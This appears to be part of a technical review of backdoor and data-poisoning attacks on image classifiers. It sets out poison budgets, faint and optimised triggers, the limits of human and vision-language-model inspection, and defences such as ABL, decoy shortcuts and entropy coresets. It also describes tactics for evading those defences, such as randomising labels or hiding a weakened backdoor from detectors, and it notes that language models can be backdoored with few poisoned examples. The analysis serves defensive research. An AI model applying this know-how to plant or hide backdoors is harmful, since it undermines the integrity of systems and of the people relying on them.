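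Wu and colleagues found less benefit from simpler rules. They trained a network on clean data and recorded how confident it was about each image. They then compared random selection with three alternatives:

- images whose correct class received the lowest probability
- images for which the network spread its probability most evenly over the classes
- images with the smallest gap between the two most likely classes

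Wu and colleagues tried each rule with four attacks that change labels, on CIFAR-10 and a dataset of traffic signs. With 10% of the data poisoned, most rules performed similarly. At 1%, random selection and the smallest-gap rule generally did better than the other two. They conclude that finding a rule that reliably beats random selection is "still an open problem".

Uncertain images did worse here, although Turner and colleagues gained a lot from images that are hard to classify. The labels may explain the difference. An ordinary frog labelled "bird" already contradicts its label, which forces the network to use the trigger. A frog that the network can barely recognise contradicts the label less, much like Turner and colleagues' noisy pictures. Hard images would then help an attacker who keeps correct labels and could hurt one who changes them. Xia and colleagues measured forgetting on images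 that already had a trigger and a wrong label, so their results don't contradict this explanation.

Even a successful selection rule makes the trigger only modestly less visible. If careful selection made each poisoned image as useful as two random ones, an attacker with a fixed number of images could make the trigger 29% weaker for a linear learner and 16% weaker for a feature learner, according to Seddik and Seddik's formulas. The attacker would also need access to many candidate images and a model trained on similar data.

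### Controlling the training

An attacker who trains the model and then delivers it can use any number of triggered images. In *LIRA*, Doan, Lao and colleagues trained an image classifier together with a second network that generates a different faint trigger for each image. The generator learns to make changes that the classifier can detect, while the classifier learns to respond to them.

The attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.005, which is about 1.3 levels out of 255 if the values run from 0 to 1. It succeeded essentially 100% of the time on four datasets, including CIFAR-10, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

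Doan and colleagues repeated Nguyen and Tran's human test with their own trigger. People judged 60.8% of the triggered images genuine and 40.0% of the genuine images altered. They were wrong 50.4% of the time overall, compared with 28.0% for WaNet. The figures for WaNet and the other older triggers are the same as in the original study, so they probably come from different participants.

The strongest evidence that a stricter perturbation limit need not reduce attack success comes from Doan and colleagues, who saw no significant difference in success when they varied the limit between 0.001 and 0.1. The attack also took about as much training time as WaNet, even though its trigger is fainter.

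However, the training loss gave clean and triggered images equal weight, and each clean image had a triggered counterpart. The result therefore doesn't show how well the attack would work with 1% of the dataset poisoned. The trade-off might return at that rate, but an attacker who controls the training has no reason to use so few triggered images.

The smallest triggers might also be hard to use. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.001 is a quarter of a brightness level, so saving the picture as an ordinary image file would probably erase the trigger. An attacker would have to feed the unrounded numbers directly into the model, which is possible in an experiment but not with a photograph or a road sign.

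An attacker who controls training can freely add poisoned examples, but the victim must accept a finished model from the attacker. LIRA's result is therefore not evidence that someone who contributes images to a dataset could use its trigger as easily.

### Accepting a lower success rate

Whether weak signals need more examples also depends on how reliable the backdoor has to be. The target in most papers is a success rate above 90%, but an attacker who can try several times may accept a much lower one.

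Seddik and Seddik's formulas imply that, with classes separated as in the worked budget curves, lowering the target from 90% to 50% reduces the number of poisoned examples needed by a factor of 4.5 at the same trigger strength. With the same number of examples, the trigger could instead be 53% weaker for a linear learner or 31% weaker for a feature learner. The lower target also shifts the budget curve down, but the curve still rises as the poison rate falls.

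Hayase and Oh's striped trigger worked 21.3% of the time with only ten ordinary poisoned images. An attacker who tried it on ten different photographs would therefore have a 91% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. They may not be, because some photographs resemble each other and the network always classifies the same picture the same way. Each failure also gives someone a chance to notice the attack. Repeated attempts are more practical against an online service than against a car that passes a stop sign once.

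*Low-ASR Backdoors* (Riaz and Yu, 2026) studies an attacker who supplies the finished model and keeps a copy, which they use to find inputs that work before sending any to the real system. The attacker first creates an ordinary backdoor with a high success rate, then weakens it by training the model further on triggered images with their correct labels.

Four existing detectors missed the weakened models. One of these, DeBackdoor, searches for triggers and scores how well they work. On CIFAR-10, the score was 0.11 for a clean model, 0.91 for a full-strength backdoor and 0.16 for a weakened one, which DeBackdoor classified as clean. Some of the backdoor remained, since triggered images still needed fewer optimisation steps to reach the target class than they did on a clean model. But this optimisation changes the image beyond adding the trigger, and similar methods can make networks with no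 backdoor misclassify images.

Riaz and Yu's attack hides a backdoor from programs that examine the model, but it doesn't make a faint trigger easier to learn. The attacker needs all the poisoned examples for the original backdoor and then more training to weaken it. Riaz and Yu didn't test whether an attacker who wanted only a low success rate could start with fewer poisoned images or a less visible trigger. Experiments with few poisoned images, such as Hayase and Oh's, are better evidence on that question, although they rarely also vary the trigger's visibility.

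## What inspecting training data by eye can catch

Someone who looks through training images can notice the trigger, a wrong label, or damage from altering the picture, such as blur or a straight edge that has become slightly curved. A faint trigger doesn't hide a wrong label or blur, and it usually requires more poisoned images, which gives an inspector more chances to notice something.

### The chance of finding a poisoned image

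Suppose an inspector looks at m images picked at random. Let p be the poisoned share of the whole dataset, and let d be the chance that the inspector notices something wrong with a poisoned image. Each image then has a chance of pd of being both poisoned and noticed, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − pd)^m.

The table gives the results for 300 images and assumed values of d. The first row uses the 75 poisoned CIFAR-10 images that the visible corner patch needed, and the other two use a poison rate that researchers often use for warps.

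| Attack | Poison rate p | Chance of noticing d | Chance of finding one in 300 images | Images needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 0.15% | 0.9 | 33% | 2,220 |
| Faint trigger, labels look right | 5% | 0.05 | 53% | 1,200 |
| Faint trigger, wrong labels | 5% | 0.8 | over 99.99% | 74 |

In both cases, the faint trigger is easier to find than the patch because the extra poisoned images outweigh the lower chance of noticing each one. Making a trigger fainter helps the attacker evade random inspection only if d falls by a larger factor than p rises. By Seddik and Seddik's formulas, halving a trigger's strength would help only if d fell below a quarter of its earlier value for a linear learner, or below a sixteenth for a feature learner.

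When the attack changes labels, d can't fall that far, because the inspector can notice the wrong label even if the trigger is invisible. Beyond some point, making the trigger fainter only forces the attacker to add more mislabelled images for the inspector to find.

At a poison rate of 5%, an inspector who knows that the classes should be equal in size may be able to detect the attack by counting labels, without opening an image. If the attacker picks 2,500 CIFAR-10 images at random and labels them all "bird", that class grows from 5,000 images to about 7,250, while each of the others shrinks to about 4,750. Nearly a third of the images labelled "bird" would show something else, so a random sample of ten from that class would include at least one wrong label about 98% of the time. If the attacker poisons only 75 images, the class gains about 68 images, and roughly 1.3% of its labels are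 wrong.

### False alarms

The formula counts a poisoned image as found when the inspector notices it, but inspectors also flag clean images. Zeng and colleagues' labellers flagged images with a trigger and a correct label at most about five percentage points more often than clean images, and images with a trigger and a wrong label about 80 points more often than clean images. The table's assumed values of 0.05 and 0.8 are therefore realistic for small photographs.

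At the labellers' error rates, an inspector who checks 300 images from a dataset with 5% poison would flag about 26 clean ones. If the poisoned images are mislabelled, the inspector would also flag 13 of the 15, all with the same label, which is a strong sign of tampering. If they are correctly labelled, only about two of them would be among the 28 flagged images, and the inspector would have to look again to pick these out by their faint triggers.

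Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) point out in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* that the same pattern in several images can raise suspicion. Zeng and colleagues' labellers saw one image at a time, which makes repetition hard to notice. Viewing many images of one class side by side would probably make a repeated patch easier to find, but it would help less with sample-specific triggers.

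### Inspecting the most suspicious images first

A program can choose which images a person should check. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, then used it to calculate the loss on every image in a training set of 50,000. They had poisoned 100 of these by adding a visible patch and changing the label. An image with the wrong label, such as a frog labelled "bird", should have a high loss.

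The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 poisoned images, about 33 times as many as the 0.6 expected on average in a random 300. Even an inspector with only a 14% chance of noticing each poisoned image would have a 95% chance of noticing at least one of the 20, if the chances were independent.

The classifier has to be trained on separate data, because a network trained on the poisoned set could learn to associate the patch with the label "bird" and give the poisoned images a low loss, which would move them down the list.

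The other 280 images at the top of the list were clean, and 80 poisoned images were further down. Missing those 80 hardly matters if the trigger is a visible patch, because an inspector who sees the same square on several mislabelled images can search the whole dataset for it. With an invisible trigger, the inspector might mistake the 20 poisoned images at the top for ordinary labelling errors and delete only those. The remaining 80 could still be enough for a backdoor if the trigger were as easy to learn as the patch, which needed only about 75 poisoned images.

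Ordinary mistakes are common enough to make this error plausible. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026), 0.8% of the labels in CIFAR-10's test set disagree with the most common answer from about 50 people. At the same rate, the 50,000 training images would contain about 400 wrong labels before anyone poisoned them. These mistakes should be spread over all ten classes, and many probably involve similar things, such as cats and dogs. An attack that gives pictures of many different objects the same wrong label produces a different pattern, so inspectors should record which wrong label each image has, as well as how many labels are wrong.

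Guo's results also support checking high-loss images. In ImageNet's validation set, 11.1% of labels were wrong, compared with 61% among the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. When Guo instead took the same number of images with the lowest average classifier confidence in the label, 58% were mislabeled. These are natural errors, not poison, but the ranking works the same way for both.

A more accurate classifier would leave fewer clean images for a person to check. The best one that Guo tested on CIFAR-10 misclassified 0.8% of the test images. If a model that accurate were trained on trustworthy labels, its predictions would differ from the labels of roughly 400 clean images in a training set of 50,000. They would presumably also differ from the labels of nearly all the poisoned images that show another class. An inspector could then find almost the whole attack by checking about 500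 images.

### Why correct labels defeat the check

The ranking finds images that don't seem to match their labels, and an inspector then confirms that the labels are wrong. Label-consistent poisoning defeats the second step, because an inspector who opens a poisoned image sees a bird labelled "bird", with at most a faint pattern or a slight blur.

The ranking might still work against some of these attacks. The changes that make Turner and colleagues' label-consistent images harder to classify might also give them a high loss under a defender's classifier, which would put them near the top of the list. Turner and colleagues didn't test this. Even then, the inspector would have to recognise the attack from traces of the alteration. An inspector who knows about such attacks could look for odd textures in images that a good classifier should handle easily.

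Other label-consistent attacks leave the object unchanged and add only a faint pattern, such as SIG's stripes. The poisoned images should be about as easy to classify as any others, unless the pattern confuses the classifier. An inspector following the ranking would then have no reason to open them, and one who did would probably miss the trigger, as Zeng and colleagues' labellers usually did.

### Vision-language models as inspectors

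A vision-language model can answer questions about a picture in words, so it can compare images with their labels far faster than people can. In *VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a language model writes questions about each label. For "airplane", it might ask whether the object is designed to fly. A vision-language model then answers these questions for each image, along with general ones such as a request to describe the picture. If fewer than half of the answers fit the label, the program removes the image.

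Zhu and colleagues tested this method on six triggers, including a patch, SSBA and WaNet. They poisoned 9% to 10% of each dataset and always changed the labels.

| Dataset | Poisoned images caught | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 2.75% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 99.9% | 1.55% |
| ImageNet, ten dog breeds | 98.7% | 4.12% |

The visibility of the trigger made almost no difference to detection. On CIFAR-10, the method caught 99.93% of the patched images and 99.96% of the warped ones. Networks trained on the remaining images had an average attack success rate of 1.6%, compared with 98.0% without the method. It also worked about equally well with a tenth as many poisoned images, as expected, because it judges each image separately.

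Zhu and colleagues say the method is unsuitable for attacks that keep labels correct. Their good result for SIG is consistent with this, because they changed the labels of the striped images in that test.

The false alarms matter more when there is little poison. With 75 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, the program would flag about 1,370 clean images and 68 mislabelled poisoned ones, so fewer than one flag in twenty would point to the attack. This is acceptable if the program deletes what it flags, since removing 3% of the clean images lowers accuracy only slightly. The number of flags in each class is more useful for finding out whether an attack took place. If the false alarms were spread evenly, each class would have about 137, and the target class would have about 205 flags in total. But some classes are harder to recognise than others, so the excess might not stand out.

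Newer and stronger models have done much worse on natural labelling errors. Guo used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to check ImageNet labels, and counted a label as wrong only when both models flagged it. On random images, they caught 47% of the wrong labels, and 68% of the labels they flagged were actually wrong. On images that classifiers had misclassified, they caught 68% of the wrong labels, and 86% of the labels they flagged were actually wrong, so vision-language models also do better when a program selects suspicious images first.

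The type of error probably explains most of the gap between the two studies. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them similar, and its remaining errors are those the original labelling process missed. A frog labelled "bird" is much easier to catch. An attacker could make wrong labels harder to catch by relabelling only images that resemble the target class, but Zhu and colleagues' method still caught 98.7% of wrong labels when every class was a breed of dog. The attacker could also choose pictures that contain both a frog and a bird, so that the new label is partly right. The network could then learn the label from the bird instead of the trigger, which could weaken the backdoor.

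Most recent work on vision-language models in this area aims to correct accidental labelling errors. *AutoVDC* (2025) uses the same two steps as Turner and colleagues' check, but a vision-language model replaces the person who reviews the suspicious cases. *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (2025) combines several such models with human judgements to find wrong and missing labels in test sets, including those of CIFAR and ImageNet.

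People can also correct their own judgements with a model's help. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators relabelled 31,250 ImageNet images, then took a second look at about 3,000 for which their labels disagreed with the original ones. During this second look, they saw several anonymous suggestions, including one from GPT-4o, an older model. For about half of these images, they replaced their own label with GPT-4o's or combined the two. Even a careful first inspection can therefore leave many errors.

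### Rare targets and tired inspectors

Human detection rates come from tests in which poisoned images were common. They made up 10% of the images in Zeng and colleagues' study, 20% in Xiang and colleagues' and half in Nguyen and Tran's. A real dataset might contain only 0.15% poisoned images, and people miss targets more often when they are rare.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which people missed four times as many targets when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers also show this effect. The cancer rate in breast screening is about 0.115%, close to the poison rate of the visible patch attack.

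Zeng and colleagues found a miss rate of 10.8% for images with a trigger and a wrong label. If rarity also made dataset inspectors miss four times as many poisoned images, that rate would rise to 43%, and the chance of finding any of the 75 patched images in a random sample of 300 would fall from 33% to about 23%. This is only an illustration, because searching a crowded X-ray image differs from judging one small photograph.

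Part of the problem is attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Habit can also contribute, because someone who has clicked "clean" several hundred times in a row may start to click before looking properly.

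The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments that tested seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only inserting short periods of common targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* investigates a related remedy. The breast-screening study, however, found that catch trials, in which researchers plant a known target, improved detection no more than having two people screen each case.

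Planting known poisoned images in a dataset gives an estimate of d, the share of poisoned images an inspector finds. If the inspector finds 12 of 20 planted images, the estimate for similar poison is 60%. The estimate is rough with only 20 images, and it is a poor guide to triggers that look different from the planted ones.

### Image size and dataset size

Most of the evidence on backdoors comes from very small images. The images in the four datasets of Wu and colleagues' benchmark are 32×32 or 64×64 pixels. At this size, ordinary blur can hide a slight warp, and it can be hard to tell what a picture shows. The low resolution may explain why Zeng and colleagues' labellers flagged 9.1% of clean images, far more than the 0.8% of CIFAR-10 test labels that Guo counts as wrong.

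Larger photographs make objects and fine distortions easier to see, but they also make a small trigger easier to miss. A 3×3-pixel patch spans nearly a tenth of the width of a CIFAR-10 image but just over 1% of the width of a 224-pixel photograph. Larger images often come with more classes too, which makes labels harder to check. In Guo's study of such images, the one human annotator marked 28% of them as unclear and missed four of 14 labels known to be wrong.

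The number of images is a bigger obstacle. At five seconds per image, one person could check all of CIFAR-10's training images in about 70 hours. The image-text model CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. Checking those at the same speed would take one person about 280 years of full-time work.

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed to attack a language model stays constant as the dataset grows. If the same is true for images, random samples lose their value as datasets grow. If 75 of 400 million images were visibly poisoned, a random sample of 300 would have about one chance in 20,000 of including any of them. There is too little evidence on images to know how realistic this case is, but a sample large enough for CIFAR-10 may be useless for data collected from the internet.

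### Inspecting images when the model is in use

If an attacker trains with a faint trigger and uses a strong one later, inspecting the images that people submit to the finished model could reveal a trigger that nobody could find in the training data.

Inspecting the images sent to a deployed classifier is an endless task, and triggers are even rarer there than in the training data. An attacker may use the trigger once among millions of ordinary images, and organisations often use a classifier so that nobody has to look at them. Checking every image makes sense only where a person is already present, such as a guard at an entrance with face recognition. Elsewhere, it is more practical to store the images and review those behind important or surprising decisions.

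Once inspectors have found one strong trigger, they can write a program to search the training data for faint copies of it, which is much easier than looking for an unknown pattern by eye. This works best for patches and overlays.

### What a clean result shows

If an inspector checks m random images and finds nothing wrong, the check rules out, with 95% confidence, attacks for which pd is above about 3/m, where p is the fraction of images that are poisoned and d is the chance that the inspector notices a poisoned image. For 300 images, that limit is 1%. If the inspector would notice 80% of wrongly labelled images, fewer than about 620 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are likely to be poisoned with wrong labels. The visible patch attack uses 75 poisoned images, which is far below that number.

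For a faint trigger with correct labels and d = 0.05, the same result rules out only poison rates above 20%. A label-consistent attack on one CIFAR-10 class can poison at most 10% of the dataset, so the clean result is almost no evidence against it. Attacks that use optimised triggers and only five poisoned images are also hard to rule out. Even if the inspector noticed 90% of the poisoned images they looked at, they would have to check about half of the dataset to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five.

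Finding nothing by eye is also weak evidence that the inspected images are safe. Many defences need a small set of clean images, and Zeng and colleagues found that a few poisoned images in this set can make the defences much less effective. One detector caught 99.95% of poisoned images when its 100 reference images were all clean, but 3.11% when one of them was poisoned. A method for removing backdoors left the attack with a success rate of 12.6% when its 1,000 images were all clean, and 81.8% when eight of them were poisoned.

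People don't remove enough of the poisoned images. Suppose Zeng and colleagues' labellers removed every image they flagged from a training set in which 10% of the images were poisoned. About 1.3% of the remaining images would still be poisoned if the attack changed both image and label, and at least 9.5% if it changed only the image.

Inspection is most worthwhile when the attacker may have changed labels. At five seconds per image, checking the 300 images with the highest loss takes 25 minutes and also finds ordinary mistakes worth correcting. If 0.15% of the images carry a visible patch, a random check needs about three hours for a 95% chance of finding one. Longer inspection adds little when triggers are faint and labels are correct, and controlling where the data come from is probably better. Cinà and colleagues recommend limiting who can change training data and recording who supplied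 or edited each part of it. If someone later discovers a backdoor, these records can help identify other images from the same source, even if the trigger is invisible.

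## Defences that rely on how a trigger is learned

A trigger works only once a network has learned it, and learning it changes how the network responds to poisoned images. A defender who runs the training can measure these responses for every image, whether or not people can see the trigger. These defences work if the network learns poisoned images differently from clean ones, and most assume that it learns the poisoned ones faster.

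### Anti-Backdoor Learning

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) uses the early gap between the loss on poisoned images and the loss on clean ones. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, tested it on CIFAR-10 in three stages:

1. Train on the whole dataset for 20 epochs, then set aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. In CIFAR-10, that gives 500 suspects. During this stage, training pushes the loss on an image back up whenever it falls below a threshold. Most clean images stay near the threshold, while images with an easily learned trigger tend to fall through it.
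2. Continue training on the other 99% of the images.
3. Train on the suspects in reverse for five epochs, so that each step raises the loss on them. This is called unlearning.

The third stage is necessary because the first misses some of the poisoned images. At a poison rate of 5%, CIFAR-10 contains 2,500 poisoned images, so at least 2,000 remain in the second stage, and the network learns the backdoor from them. But all the poisoned images share a trigger, so unlearning 500 of them also weakens the backdoor learned from the rest. If the suspected images are clean, unlearning damages what the network has learned about ordinary images and leaves the backdoor in place.

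ABL should therefore work best on triggers that networks learn easily. When a trigger is fainter or rarer, the loss on poisoned images falls later, and easy clean images take their places on the list. An attack with only 75 poisoned images could fill at most 15% of the list, even if its trigger is easy to learn.

ABL also lowers accuracy when the training data is clean, because it always treats 1% of the data as suspect. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, Zhao and Wressnegger measured an accuracy of 83.4% with ABL and 94.6% with ordinary training. On Tiny ImageNet, ABL reduced accuracy from 62.2% to 37.5%.

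### A list of suspects with no poison in it

Wu and colleagues tested ABL against the label-consistent attack from Turner and colleagues, and counted how many of the 500 images that ABL flagged as suspect were poisoned. All 500 were poisoned at a poison rate of 10%, but none were at 5%, so unlearning them could not remove the backdoor.

At the 5% poisoning rate, a random selection of 500 images would have included about 25 poisoned ones, so the list was worse than chance. This is probably because the attack makes its images harder to classify, so the clearest clean photographs had the lowest loss and the poisoned images had higher loss.

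The result at 10% may be an extreme case. If the rates are shares of the whole dataset, the attack poisoned half of the target class at 5% and all of it at 10%, which would make the trigger unusually easy to learn. Wu and colleagues' measurements of accuracy on a sample of clean training images fit this explanation. The network's accuracy was 99% at the 5% rate and 92% at the 10% rate, and a network that failed on most clean images of one of the ten classes would lose about that much.

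ABL doesn't always fail at the lower poisoning rate. Zhao and Wressnegger also poisoned half of one CIFAR-10 class with a label-consistent attack, and ABL cut the attack's success rate to 1.5%. ABL's success must therefore depend on the details of the attack and the training as well as the number of poisoned images.

Wu and colleagues class this trigger as visible, so the case is evidence about slow learning rather than faintness. But a faint trigger that a network learns slowly could escape both an inspector and the early-loss filter, especially if the labels are correct. A slowly learned trigger may not produce a working backdoor at all, though it sometimes does, as Alex and colleagues found with their faint noise overlay.

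### A decoy for the backdoor

Two defences from 2026 try to widen the difference between poisoned and clean images instead of relying on the gap that appears by itself. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, give the network an easy place to store the backdoor and then remove it. (They are not the team that built the vision-language check VDC.)

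The defence adds a shallow branch, the shortcut, that runs from the input image to the final classifier. Both branches train on all the data. A shallow branch can't learn much about birds or frogs, but it can learn a simple trigger quickly. At the start of training, the gradients at the outputs of the two branches were about equally large. Within six epochs, the shortcut's gradients were more than 20 times larger than the main branch's on images with a BadNets patch, and over 1,000 times larger on images with SIG's faint stripes. On clean images, the two stayed about equal.

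Left alone, the main branch would eventually learn the backdoor too, so Zhu and colleagues control how the branches share the work. They measure each branch's uncertainty about an image by its entropy,

H = −Σ p · ln p,

where p is the probability the branch gives to each class and the sum runs over all classes. With ten classes, an even guess has an entropy of 2.30. A branch that is 99% sure of one class and spreads the rest evenly has an entropy of 0.08. The combined prediction gives each branch a weight proportional to its entropy. If the shortcut's entropy for an image is 0.08 and the main branch's is 1.5, the main branch gets 95% of the weight. It can therefore still learn the easy clean images that the shortcut learned first.

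This weighting would also let the main branch learn the poisoned images. To prevent that, Zhu and colleagues penalise the two branches for representing an image similarly or making the same prediction. Two more terms keep the shortcut close to what it learned in the previous epoch and keep the main branch away from it. After training, they delete the shortcut, which removes most of the backdoor. The whole process took 27% longer than ordinary training.

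### Training on the uncertain images

Zhao and Wressnegger's defence selects a coreset, a smaller set of training images that is nearly as informative as the full one. They keep the images that a network stays uncertain about and discard the rest, including many easy clean ones, rather than trying to find every poisoned image.

They first train on the whole dataset for ten epochs and use the average entropy of the correctly classified images to decide how many images to keep. For the next 40 epochs, they record each image's entropy, rescale it to lie between 0 and 1, and average it over the epochs. They average because selecting images from a single epoch sometimes let in many poisoned ones. They then train a new network on only the images with the highest averages. During the selection, they also switch off random cropping and flipping so that the network learns any trigger more steadily.

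Networks learn WaNet's warp more slowly, and entropy alone did not exclude all the images it had altered. In each selection epoch, Zhao and Wressnegger therefore also train the network towards softened labels on the images where its confidence is already low, which lowers that confidence further. With ten classes, these labels give a probability of 19% to the labelled class and 9% to each of the others. Most of the low-confidence images are clean, so the gap in entropy between clean and poisoned images grows.

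The coresets contained 54% to 58% of CIFAR-10, and networks trained on them were as accurate as networks trained on all the data (94.4% on average in both cases). For WaNet, 0.2% of the coreset was still poisoned, or about 58 images, which is far fewer than WaNet needed in Hou and colleagues' tests. If a trigger needs many examples, the filter can miss a few poisoned images and still prevent a backdoor.

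### Results on faint and sample-specific triggers

The table gives attack success rates for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with each defence. The first and last result columns come from Zhao and Wressnegger, who generally poisoned 5% of the dataset. The middle two come from Zhu and colleagues, who generally poisoned 10%. A dash means the source paper didn't report that combination.

| Trigger | ABL, 5% poison | ABL, 10% poison | Decoy shortcut | Entropy coreset |
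|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Label-consistent patch | 1.5% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Blended overlay | 35.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| SIG stripes, correct labels | – | 5.6% | 0.0% | – |
| SSBA | 1.0% | – | – | 1.2% |
| Input-Aware | 3.1% | 94.2% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| WaNet | 60.0% | 19.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Adaptive blend | 62.4% | – | – | 5.7% |

ABL is reliable against the patches but not against the other triggers. Its 60.0% for WaNet averages five runs with a standard deviation of 49 points, which suggests that in most runs it either worked or failed completely. The two results for Input-Aware differ by 91 points, so how researchers build the attack must matter a lot.

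Faintness doesn't predict these failures well. SSBA is faint, but ABL stopped it on CIFAR-10. Other evidence on SSBA suggests that the network learns a trace the encoder leaves in every image, which could explain this result. On German traffic signs, however, SSBA still succeeded 99.9% of the time against ABL, and even the BadNets patch succeeded 53% of the time on average. Clean traffic signs are easier to learn than CIFAR-10 photographs, so some of them probably have losses as low as those of the poisoned images.

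The two newer defences did well against nearly every trigger. The entropy coreset did worst against the adaptive blend, whose training images contain only parts of the overlay. As in Adap-Patch, some triggered images also keep their correct labels. Zhu and colleagues did not test SSBA, so the decoy's performance against that type of faint, sample-specific noise is unknown.

Their results for WaNet and Input-Aware also depend heavily on the shortcut's design. In a separate test on a smaller network, they changed the number of processing blocks in the shortcut and removed its attention step, which highlights the most relevant parts of an image.

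| Shortcut | BadNets patch | Input-Aware | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 0.0% | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| Two blocks (standard for this network) | 0.0% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Two blocks, no attention | 0.0% | 88.1% | 81.4% |
| Three blocks | 0.0% | 65.2% | 80.4% |

Any of the four shortcuts could trap an easily learned patch, but only one could trap the harder triggers. Zhu and colleagues suggest adjusting the shortcut when new attacks appear, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack's success, so they can't tell which size is right. The standard rule, which gives the shortcut one block for each time the main network halves the image's resolution, did carry over to larger networks. On ResNet-18, where the rule gives three blocks, WaNet succeeded only 1.9% of the time.

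Both defences separate poisoned from clean images less well at a poison rate of 1%. Zhu and colleagues found that the shortcut absorbed some easily learned clean images, which lowered accuracy under the patch and overlay attacks, although the backdoor mostly stayed out of the main network. They did not test attacks that use correctly labelled images at this rate, because these were already weak with 10% of the target class poisoned. Zhao and Wressnegger's coresets included a few more poisoned images, but attack success stayed below 5%. Neither team tested lower rates.

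### Slowing the backdoor down on purpose

An attacker who knows about these defences could try to make the trigger slower to learn. Zhao and Wressnegger tested this by giving some of the poisoned images random labels instead of the target label. The random labels contradict the backdoor, so the network takes longer to make confident predictions on images with the trigger. The table shows success rates without and with the entropy coreset, at a total poison rate of 5%.

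| Poisoned images with random labels | Blended, no defence | Blended, coreset | SSBA, no defence | SSBA, coreset | Input-Aware, no defence | Input-Aware, coreset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.0% | 2.4% | 94.1% | 1.4% | 98.8% | 5.7% |
| 30% | 85.1% | 3.9% | 89.4% | 3.7% | 89.5% | 9.8% |
| 50% | 64.7% | 9.7% | 65.9% | 18.7% | 71.3% | 30.0% |

Slower learning helps the attacker avoid the filter, but it also weakens the attack. When half of the labels were random, more poisoned images got into the coreset, and the success rate without any defence fell by about 30 points. This is little help to an attacker who needs a reliable backdoor, but one who can try several times might accept a success rate of 30%, particularly if the alternative is about 1%. Random labels would also make the poisoned images look more like ordinary labelling mistakes.

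In another test, Zhao and Wressnegger poisoned the images for which a clean network's predictions were most uncertain. WaNet's success rate fell to 79.1% without a defence and rose from 0.9% to 6.4% against the coreset. Here too, the drop was larger than the gain.

### More poison can make a backdoor easier to remove

Poisoning more images to compensate for a faint trigger raises the risk that inspection will expose the attack, and can also make the attack less successful against some defences. Wu and colleagues measured attack success at five poison rates, from 0.1% to 10%, after applying each of many defences. Against several that filter the training data, success kept rising with the poison rate, because a filter that misses a fixed share of the poison leaves more behind when there is more to begin with. Against four that retrain the finished network on a small clean dataset, success first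 rose with the poison rate and then fell sharply.

Wu and colleagues suggest that retraining disrupts the backdoor in a heavily poisoned network because the network fits clean images less well, so its weights change more than those of a lightly poisoned network, which already fits them well. Another defence removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes. Against SIG, it removed 328 neurons at a poison rate of 5% and 466 at 10%. The label-consistent and SIG examples may exaggerate the effect, since poisoning 10% of the dataset could put the trigger on every image in the target class.

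### Measuring how much poison a training process tolerates

A defender can also estimate the risk before any attack. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) propose poisoning one's own data with a harmless test trigger and measuring what share of the examples must be poisoned before the network learns the trigger. They call this share the resistance point. In practice, they take the poison rate at which the attack's success is halfway between its values with no poison and with every example poisoned, and they estimate it by training 27 networks at poison rates from 0.001% to 1%.

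The test trigger is a random pattern covering 5% of the input, so it is easy to see and easy to learn. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that any realistic attack would use a smaller or subtler trigger and need more poisoned examples, so the test would give a lower limit on the number needed. They exclude larger triggers because an attacker willing to use one that conspicuous could often fool the network without poisoning its data, by covering 2% to 10% of the picture with a specially designed patch.

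Their results on CIFAR-10 are in the expected order. The last column gives the number of images after they searched for training settings, such as the learning rate and the amount of label noise, that make backdoors harder to learn.

| Trigger | Resistance point (share of the dataset) | Images | Images with resistant settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test pattern on 5% of the input | 0.006% | 3 | 16 |
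| Optimised pattern, correct labels (Narcissus) | 0.018% | 9 | 33 |
| Single pixel | 0.194% | 97 | 294 |
| Pattern that changes size and position | 0.256% | 128 | 388 |

The optimised pattern needed only six more images than the test pattern, even though its images were correctly labelled. It was not especially faint, since it could change pixel values by up to 32 levels, but the small difference in the number of images suggests that optimisation can offset much of the disadvantage of a subtler trigger.

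Other optimised or specially designed triggers may need even fewer poisoned images than the test pattern. Song and colleagues' frequency-band trigger worked with two, and ShadowPrint with five. The numbers are not directly comparable, because these attacks used other training procedures and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained their CIFAR-10 networks for only ten epochs. But they are close enough that the test result is not a guaranteed lower limit. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov themselves exclude triggers that attackers derive from advance knowledge of the model.

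They describe Hayase and Oh's attack as an order of magnitude weaker than the test pattern because it needs 0.08% of the data instead of 0.006%. But the 0.08% is of a two-class dataset with 10,000 images, so the attack needs eight images, compared with three for the test pattern. A defender worried about optimised triggers could run the same audit with a trigger optimised on a surrogate model.

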